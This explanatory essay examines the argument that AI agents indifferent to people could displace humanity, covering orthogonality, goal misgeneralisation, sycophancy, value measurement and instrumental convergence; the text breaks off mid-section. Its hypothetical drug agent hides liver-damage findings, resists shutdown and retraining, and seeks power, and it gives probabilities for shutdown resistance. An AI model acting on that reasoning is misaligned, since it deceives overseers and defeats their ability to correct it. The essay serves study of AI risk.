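# The argument that AI agents indifferent to people would replace humanity, and how narrow AI tools differ

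## The argument and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers and campaigners expect general-purpose AI agents to displace humanity. By an agent, they mean a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to bring about a goal. A general-purpose agent can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. They argue that such agents would displace people, even without hating them, if the agents' goals gave no weight to human welfare and the agents were capable enough to act on those goals. The same people tend to welcome narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a few, such as predicting the shape of a protein. They think these systems can give doctors and scientists most of what they want from AI.

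The best-known version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI would neither hate people nor love them, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In October 2025, according to The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), several Nobel laureates and celebrities signed a statement of concern about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

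### Six premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers are building general-purpose agents.
2. Such agents may have goals that give people no weight.
3. Agents with such goals tend to seek power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.
4. Sufficiently capable agents would get it.
5. They would then displace people.
6. Narrow tools do not run this course.

Two systems from drug development illustrate this. One is a model that suggests drug candidates. A chemist gives it a target protein, and it returns a ranked list of molecules, then stops. The other is an agent that a company has told to bring a drug to market and given a budget, an email account and logins at several contract laboratories.

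Premises 1 to 5 are about the second system, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Companies might never hand over that much control. The agent might come to really care about patients during training. It might do its job without seeking more than its budget, or it might seek more and be stopped by the bank, the regulator or the security team. It might even gain a great deal of power without displacing people. Premise 6 could also be false on its own, for instance if somebody connects the candidate model to the agent.

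Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assessed a closely related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He used six premises of his own, running from the feasibility of powerful planning systems by 2070 to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. His combined estimate was roughly 5 percent, which he raised to over 10 percent a year later. With this method, the combined probability falls as uncertain premises are added. Someone who gives each of the first five premises of the argument set out above an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all five together about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). That figure is not the total risk from AI, since, as Carlsmith points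 out, there are many other reasons to worry about it.

People accept some of the premises without accepting others. Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan a similar list and asked which items he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the first item too full of jargon to say whether he agreed.

### Narrow or general, tool or agent

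Narrow and general describe the range of tasks a system can do. Tool and agent describe who chooses the ends and takes the important actions. Slogans tend to merge the two distinctions, but all four combinations exist:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A model that suggests drug candidates | A driverless taxi |
| General-purpose | A language model answering a chemist's questions | An agent with orders to bring a drug to market |

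The argument accuses the general-purpose agent and acquits the narrow tool. It gives no verdict on the taxi or the chatbot.

The line between tools and agents is also blurry. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the world and one's own options, having goals, forming expectations about each option, deciding, planning and self-monitoring, learning when outcomes differ from expectations, and doing all this more or less without outside control. By that standard, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up could count as a very limited agent. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, typically does not count because it takes no action beyond making the prediction, and the same is true of the drug-candidate model.

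AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a worse term. It roughly means AI that matches capable people across most cognitive tasks, but writers set different thresholds, and Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* treats the vagueness as convenient for the people raising the money. Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be an agent, which matters a lot here. OpenAI's charter, which that article quotes, requires agency by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In his essay *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank and campaign group, uses an older definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg, under which AGI is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at human level or better. A very capable system that only answered questions could meet Legg's definition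 but not OpenAI's.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Suppose the chemist asks one which compounds might block a certain protein, and it returns five names with reasons. The model has served as a tool, because nothing further happens if she then closes her laptop.

To get an agent out of the same model, an engineer writes a program around it (the trade calls this scaffolding). The program holds the goal, a running record, and a list of actions it knows how to carry out, such as searching the literature, running a simulation, sending an email or placing an order. In outline:

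```
record = goal
repeat:
    action = model(record)
    if action == "finished": stop
    result = carry_out(action)
    record = record + action + result
```

If the goal is "bring a drug to market", the model might first output a search for known inhibitors. The program runs the search and adds the results to the record. The model then outputs an order for a toxicity test, which the program sends to a laboratory. The test finds that the molecule is toxic, the program adds that result to the record, and the model outputs a plan for a different molecule. Even after a hundred passes through this loop, the model is the same one that answered the chemist's question. But a program, rather than the chemist, now acts on the model's output and gives it the results.

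By 2024, *The Hopium Wars* described the most capable systems as hybrids of this sort, in which a language model was connected to long-term memory, compilers and databases and called several times to produce an answer. An online explainer, *AI may pursue goals*, describes the conversion as easy, since a good planning tool can be told to keep coming up with actions that serve the goal. The software is easy to build, but the resulting agent may not work well. An error at one step enters the record used for the next, so a loop around a weak model mostly accumulates mistakes. How dangerous the agent could be still depends on the model inside it.

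Engineers also use the word "tools" for systems that an agent uses, such as the search engine and the ordering system in this example. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes a shift towards agents that write their own tools. An agent that uses or makes tools is still an agent, so premise 6 does not exempt it.

Premise 1 is the easiest of the six to support. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says that agents that independently pursue complex goals already exist, and that programmers are "beginning to cede authority" to them. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and the pollster Morning Consult in which 99 percent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. That figure includes developers who were only exploring them, and an agent that processes invoices is hardly general-purpose. But OpenAI's charter shows that at least one leading developer wants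 general-purpose agents, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sees current research as headed for AGI agents and then superintelligent ones.

However, Chai and Railton also note that, for now, people mostly set the goals, and the systems have latitude only over sub-goals and plans. In the drug case, the company supplies the goal. So premise 2 needs an explanation, either that the assignment leaves people out or that training produces an agent that pursues something other than its assignment.

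### Indifference and hostility

A hostile agent would have harming people as one of its goals, while people would matter to an indifferent agent only so far as they helped or hindered its goals. An indifferent agent trying to get a drug approved would hide a finding of liver damage because the finding delays approval, not because it wants patients to suffer, and would publish the finding just as readily if that sped approval up. In the list he put to Caplan, Yudkowsky said that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost for an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

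Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and a prominent voice on the subject, put the argument this way in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026): "it's not because it hates you, it's because it wants to do something else". His example was an AI that cools the whole planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold. He admitted that such scenarios were "not grounded in anything" and served only to show the AI's lack of concern for people. But in Zeta Luiss' *The growing fear of superhuman AI* he warns of "malevolent superintelligence", a stronger claim that the argument doesn't need. In the same article, Tom Bibby of the campaign group PauseAI comes closer to indifference with his comparison to farm animals. Human dominance has been good for some dogs and terrible for pigs, which have something people want and cannot fight back.

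An agent that is indifferent to people can still act against them. Carlsmith contrasts such an agent with the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to stay. If an agent's plans require the budget, the laboratories and its own continued operation, it would have a reason to work against anyone about to take these away, whatever it felt or didn't feel about that person.

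Premise 6 is only that a narrow system would not itself seek power, which is a weaker claim than "narrow AI is safe". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a case from 2022 that is almost identical to the drug-candidate model in the example. Researchers took a system for designing non-toxic medicines and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. That is a frightening result from a narrow tool, but people chose the new objective, and someone would still have had to act on the list of molecules for it to cause harm.

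### Tegmark and Yampolskiy on tools

Tegmark built a public campaign on premise 6 in the autumn of 2024. At Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, he argued for "tool AI" in place of AGI, which according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* could turn into a "digital species" that displaces humanity. The wording around that phrase is the reporter's. Web Summit's own account, *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024), quotes him as saying that whoever gets AGI first "is going to lose control to this future machine species".

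A week later, Tegmark (2024) responded in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* to a commission that had advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. He urged the United States to build "game-changing Tool AI" for industry, science, education, healthcare and defence instead. He added that the world's leading experts agree there is no way to predict or control a system better than people at general problem solving. His essay from the month before is evidence against this claim, because it names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among those who think AI could take over but predict that they will not lose control of it. And Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, on stage with Tegmark in Lisbon, dismissed both apocalyptic and utopian predictions and expected AI to settle into society much as the internet did.

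Tegmark defines tool AI in a way that makes premise 6 close to true by definition. *The Hopium Wars* describes it as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals", and then excludes AGI because nobody knows how to control it. An agent would therefore count as a tool as long as people could control it, and Tegmark does list autonomous driving and present-day military AI among his tools. Premise 6 could turn out false only if "tool" means a system that gives answers or does bounded tasks and leaves the choice of ends and the important actions to people. Whether people can control such a system is then a separate question. Google Maps, an older example from Holden Karnofsky quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is a tool in this sense because it displays a route and the traveller decides whether to use it.

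Yampolskiy's position is closer to this. He said in Zeta Luiss that "it's critical not to confuse tools with agents", but immediately went on to warn against confusing subhuman intelligence with superhuman, which is a different mistake. He was clearer on the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, where he said "we have to create tools, not agents to replace humans". His main example is protein folding, where developers train an advanced system for that one job and a person uses it to cure diseases. One reason he gave for preferring tools is that they are easier to test. Someone who builds a flight scheduler can list the ways it might go wrong, such as a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, and check each one, but nobody can write that list for a system that invents new physics. Yampolskiy argues more broadly that no one could control a superintelligence at all.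 *On Controllability of AI* (2020) therefore favours collections of narrow AIs, though it acknowledges that in combination they may act as an AGI.

Some critics reject the vocabulary altogether. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* starts from a humanist idea of agency, in which a person acts with forethought and uses AI for her own purposes, and argues that AI should remain a tool under her control. This view of how people should use AI is quite compatible with Yampolskiy's, but it is a weak objection to premise 1. Tegmark answers people who say machines can't have goals by pointing out that someone with a heat-seeking missile behind them does not care whether it has goals in any human sense. Likewise, the loop described above places orders and sends emails whether or not philosophers would say it has agency.

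### Three meanings of "replace"

Nextgov reports that Tegmark asked his Lisbon audience who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete and replace it, and that no one raised a hand. Yampolskiy, in The Singju Post's transcript, warns against building "a general replacement for all of human labor and humanity as a whole". Both statements combine the loss of people's economic role with the replacement of humanity, although either could happen without the other.

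AI could replace people in their jobs. The drug agent would do the work of the chemists, the trial managers and the staff who write to the regulator, but the company's board could still cancel the project. Yampolskiy expects human-level agents to automate any cognitive job and eventually all physical labour. He told The Great Simplification that this was "one of the best outcomes", since people would still be alive to enjoy it.

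Humanity loses control when AI systems make the decisions and hold the resources, and people cannot take either back. This could happen through a takeover against people's will, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more gradual route, in which competition pushes companies and armies to hand over one decision after another until they depend on the systems. A company has partly lost control in this way if its board approves whatever the AI agent proposes because every rival does the same and no director can follow the reasoning any longer. Carlsmith's fifth premise, permanent disempowerment, is about this loss of control, which can happen without anyone dying.

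Finally, AI could replace people as a species, with humans dying out and machines carrying on. Yudkowsky's remark about atoms refers to this kind of replacement, which needs the most argument. Evidence that agents are taking over office work supports the prediction about jobs, but on its own gives very little support to the prediction about extinction. Premise 5 is therefore several claims of different strength, and someone might accept the claim about control and reject the one about survival.

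A few people accept that humanity will probably lose control and don't mind. *The Hopium Wars* counts among them the computer scientist Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon, founder of the pro-acceleration movement e/acc. It quotes Sutton's question, "Why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" They disagree with Tegmark about whether the outcome would be bad. Carlsmith does not assume that people should always keep power, either, but he wants to avoid disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them.

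## Why a capable agent might not care about people

Premise 2 is that general-purpose agents may have goals that give people no weight. People often object that this can't be true of a really intelligent system, because an agent clever enough to get a drug through trials and regulatory approval would surely understand that the point of a drug is to help patients.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent could understand all this and still not care. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent with any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

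The argument for the thesis is that a planner searches for actions that lead to some outcome, and the search works equally well for any outcome. The drug agent could use the same knowledge of regulators to get its own drug approved or to keep a rival's drug off the market. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

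This shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility and says it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to build in. The thesis equally allows for a superintelligence devoted to patients. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* presents a longer defence by Stuart Armstrong, who argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, a range that would include kind ones.

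People often take the thesis to mean much more. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from "AI could be unfriendly" to "there is a substantial chance that it will be", and sometimes to "intelligence tells you nothing about goals". On the last reading, an AI's goals are like a random draw from a vast space of goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival, so disaster is almost certain. In the post's informal poll, 14 of 16 people chose something close to this reading, although most respondents to a differently worded poll chose a reading that claims only possibility.

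But developers want a product that people can live with, and they discard many models that fall short, so an AI's goals aren't drawn at random. Bostrom's one claim about likelihood was that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That was more plausible when people imagined a programmer writing the goal by hand than it is for systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing.

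### Would a general intelligence reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but they think the two don't combine into a valid argument because the senses differ.

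Müller and Cannon ask why, if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, a system that far exceeds people in almost every domain could not reflect on its goals as people can. Somebody raised to care only about paperclips, for example, might decide that this was a silly way to live. If "intelligence" instead means instrumental intelligence throughout, a system can be superhuman without being a threat. The Go-playing program AlphaGo already has superhuman instrumental intelligence within its game, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody turns it off.

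Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. In the usual story, it can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but it never thinks that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second, because an AI able to see what is relevant to winning should also be able to see that its goals are worth examining.

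In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could examine its goals, but argues that it would judge any change by the goals it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always to keep its current goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and its paperclips, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser switches to ecosystem preservation. The maximiser switches because that leads to more paperclips.

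Similarly, he argues that AlphaGo+++ can consider the claim that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim may be false, in which case a more intelligent system would be less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "reduces the world's pleasure", the system can see that the claim is true and still have no reason to act on it, just as an atheist can know what the Ten Commandments forbid without feeling bound by them.

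Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but doesn't claim to refute it. Even if it were true, people might not be safe. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might have reason to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon finish by warning that they could be wrong and that the risk deserves study.

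Häggström has the stronger argument, at least for an agent with one fixed final goal. But it is unclear whether a trained AI would have such a goal. People who change their minds about how to live usually do it by weighing one thing they care about against another, and an agent with several conflicting goals might do the same. Häggström discusses a similar suggestion from Armstrong, that a reflecting AI's goals might settle at one of a limited number of end points, depending on where they began. So reflection might strengthen a concern for patients that the agent already had. There is much less reason to expect reflection to create that concern, and whether the agent has it at the start depends on training.

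### How training could produce indifference

Whatever goals a language model has are a by-product of its training, since nobody writes a final goal into it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the usual process. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

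An agent can become indifferent to people if its reward leaves out something they value. Suppose the company trains its drug agent on simulated projects and gives it a point for each approval. The agent earns the point if it hides evidence of liver damage and the simulated regulator doesn't notice. It keeps the point even if patients later fall ill, so considering them never improves its score.

OpenAI ran into a mild version of this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. An update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which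 had been limiting flattery. People often like agreement, so they may give a thumbs-up to advice that turns out to be bad for them a month later. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback".

The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. The quick response is fairly reassuring about obvious faults in a chatbot, but less so about faults that show up slowly or in an agent whose actions nobody can undo. The episode also does not show that GPT-4o had a hidden goal of its own, since a model can learn to flatter without wanting anything.

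An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its developers have chosen the right reward. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same score in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

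This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any system that learns. The drug agent could go wrong this way even if its reward measured patients' health perfectly. If every drug that helped patients in training also won approval, the agent might come to pursue approval, and nobody would notice until a drug could win approval without helping patients.

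In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had come to treat a means as an end, which matters for premise 3 because money and access are useful for many goals, much as keys are useful for opening chests.

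Making an agent more capable doesn't necessarily make it care about people. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a separate model of what counts as reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

In CoinRun, however, Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalisation improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. The fix was easy once they knew that training had to separate the coin from the end of the level. Developers of a general-purpose agent would have to identify the important coincidences in its training before the agent met a situation where they no longer held.

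Finally, training might produce behaviour that imitates care without any motive behind it. A model trained on millions of kind letters can write what a kind person would write, and the reward signals score only what it writes or does. If the drug agent sends an anxious trial volunteer a thoughtful reply, it might be concerned for her, or it might have learned that such replies score well. Training would reinforce both equally. The imitation need not be deceitful, and an agent that never stopped imitating care would treat people well. The danger is that it might stop when its situation no longer resembles its training, or when the imitation interferes with something it does pursue.

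### The book's stronger claim

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers should expect such failures. They say that engineers do not design a modern AI's motives but adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, and that many different sets of motives would produce that behaviour. They conclude that a mature superintelligence's preferences would be complicated, impossible in practice to predict and almost certainly different from what its makers wanted.

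Some proponents of this argument compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, and it produced people who like sweet food and sex. People later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without serving the purpose the desires evolved for. Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison to make the more modest point that complex environments are full of substitutes for any difficult goal.

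The comparison with evolution shows that strong selection for one thing can produce a desire for another. It is weaker support for "almost certainly", because AI developers can read what their models write, invent situations to test their motives, and train them on descriptions of what the developers want, and evolution had no equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that developers can't check whether these methods work where it matters, because a superintelligence will have options that no system had in training, and developers may not survive to correct a mistake. Much of the disagreement is over whether good behaviour in today's models is any evidence that much more capable models would behave well.

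### Reasons to expect something better

Older discussions of AI risk often featured a machine that didn't understand what people meant. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a robot that is told to make dinner, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. Language models have largely removed that version of the problem. Any current chatbot would know not to cook the cat, because language models learn a great deal about human norms from text, without anyone having to list them.

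Knowing what people value is different from valuing it, as Häggström's argument shows. A con artist can understand other people's feelings without caring about them. But this knowledge still makes training easier. Rewarding a model for considering patients' interests can work much better if the model already has a rich concept of what is good for a patient than if it must build one from scores alone. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises the more speculative possibility that a system might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

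The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a different argument in a 2023 article, concluding that language agents are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning alone. Language agents use a language model for reasoning and keep their goals, plans and memories as ordinary text, much like the loop described earlier. A developer can give such an agent its goal in English, such as getting a coin, without having to design a score that captures the goal or hope that the agent infers it from rewards. The agent's plans are also in English, so people can read them and object.

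This is a good argument against assuming that every agent will be like the CoinRun one, but it depends on the language model inside the agent pursuing what the text says. Developers increasingly train these models with reinforcement learning to make them better at long agentic tasks, which brings back the problem of choosing rewards. The GPT-4o update made the model flatter people, though nobody had asked for that. A written plan may also leave out some of what caused the agent's choice.

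Some developers now try to train a character as well as a set of skills. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, describes the values and judgement the company wants Claude to have, including care for the people it talks to and for others its actions affect. It mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules. The stated aim is a system that cares about people for their own sake, which directly targets premise 2. But the constitution also says that training is imperfect and that a particular model could end up with mistaken values, so it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight.

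Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, thinks making AI care about people may be the only approach that works in the long run. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. He argued that people would not be able to dominate smarter machines and should aim instead for the relationship between a baby and its mother, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He acknowledged that he did not know how to do this technically. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also speaking there, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

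Hinton accepts most of the argument's reasoning about intelligence and control but denies that indifference is inevitable. His proposal, to build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby, is still a research aim. Maternal care evolved over a long time, so the example shows that strong care for a weaker being can exist, but not that training can produce it on demand.

### Measuring a model's values

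If developers could measure what models value, they would not have to settle this by analogy. Mazeika and colleagues tried to do so with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and required each to choose the one it preferred. Then they fitted a utility, a number for how much the model values an outcome, to the pattern of choices. Because a model doesn't always answer the same way, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

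```
P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three options produced a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

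GPT-4o's choices implied some unpleasant values, such as a willingness to trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life and a preference for its own wellbeing over that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates come from curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10. But these values show biased concern for people rather than indifference. A system whose goals gave human lives no weight would have no reason to prefer more of them to fewer unless they were useful to it.

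Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, though some capable ones were not. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values, which is a problem if those values are wrong. More capable models had more similar values, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training text. This similarity is evidence against the version of orthogonality that says you can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, at least for systems built this way.

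Later studies found the values less stable. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked for some choices with no context and for others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models' preferences among broad kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift that large would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about four for one, or twenty-five for one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context in the test of country preferences.

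Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable (a treatment might range from slightly easing a disease to curing it). They had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose the statement at least as often each time it improves. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3 percent of these comparisons, or 58.6 percent when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1 percent without reasoning and 74.3 percent with it. The test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that coherent values emerge as models grow.

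Even superficial changes to a question can change how models answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) altered only the format of questions about cultural preferences, and the models' measured preferences often moved by more than one standard deviation of the human answers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) translated 18 dilemmas into English and found that the average profile of the eight models it compared moved noticeably, though the models' positions relative to one another stayed much the same.

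None of these measurements can be used to distinguish care from its imitation, because a model that imitates a kind person will choose what a kind person would choose. Coherence doesn't settle the question, since a good actor can be consistent and people who really care about others can be swayed by how a question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple statistical method could predict an outcome's utility from the models' internal activity, with better accuracy in larger models. This is better evidence than answers alone that the models represent values. Ajayi and colleagues likewise cite research in which a model's persona corresponds to stable internal representations and is more than surface behavior. But a model would also need to represent a character's values to play that character well.

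Researchers would learn more from what an agent does when caring about people means giving up something its training rewarded. They could give the drug agent a finding of liver damage, a strong incentive to win approval and every reason to think that nobody will check. If the agent reported the damage in many varied cases like this, without having worked out that it was being tested, they would have better grounds for trusting it than any number of forced choices could provide.

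## Why an agent with almost any goal might seek power

Premise 3 is that agents whose goals give people no weight tend to seek power, even if nobody trains them to want it. The usual argument is that power helps with nearly every goal, so an agent would want it as a means to its own goals.

### Omohundro's chess robot

An early version of the argument comes from *The basic AI drives* (2008), by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. He argued that, unless its builders took special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

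The reason is that the robot can't win games while it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors. It would also gain from keeping copies of itself in different places, since losing any one of them would then matter less.

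Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have them "unless explicitly counteracted", so he thought careful designers could limit them.

Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*, which also set out his orthogonality thesis. His claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that some means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes survival, resources, self-improvement and keeping one's goals unchanged. The drug agent in the earlier examples would benefit from all of these. It can't win approval for a drug after the company has switched it off, and a larger budget would pay for more trials. It also has the same reason as Häggström's paperclip maximiser to keep its goal, and therefore to avoid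 retraining.

Goal preservation is the most disputed item on the list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require it, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. Their point about rationality is fair, but an agent that ranks its plans by how many approvals it expects from each would still put "let them retrain me" near the bottom, since it ranks them before its goal changes.

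### One outcome against three

Much of this follows from counting the outcomes an agent can reach. Suppose the company is about to switch the drug agent off. If the agent lets it, the only possible outcome is that the project ends. If the agent stays on, it can choose among three others: getting a heart drug approved, getting a cancer drug approved, or selling the trial data.

Suppose also that nobody knows what the agent wants. We can represent this ignorance by drawing its goal at random, without favouring any outcome and without ties. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. It prefers shutdown only if shutdown is its favourite, so the probability that it prefers to stay on is 3/4. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, that probability would be 99 percent.

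The cancer drug is also the favourite only a quarter of the time, so most random goals favour something else. Shutdown differs because the agent can't choose anything afterwards. If it stays on, it can still pick whichever of the other three outcomes it likes best.

The result depends on the agent having that later choice. If staying on led to one of the three outcomes by luck, the agent would be comparing a gamble with a certainty. Under fairly natural assumptions about the random draw, the chance that it preferred to stay on would fall to 1/2.

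It also depends on resistance being free. Suppose the agent's utilities for the four outcomes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that resisting shutdown costs it an amount c on the same scale. The chance that it resists is then

```
3/4 − c + c⁴/4
```

If trying involves a loss of 0.25, this falls to about 50 percent, and with a loss of 0.5 it falls to about 27 percent. If trying involves no loss, the agent will try whenever it prefers to stay on, even with only a 1 percent chance of success.

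### Power as an average over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. An agent takes actions to move among a finite number of states, and a reward function R gives it a reward for each state it visits. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward.

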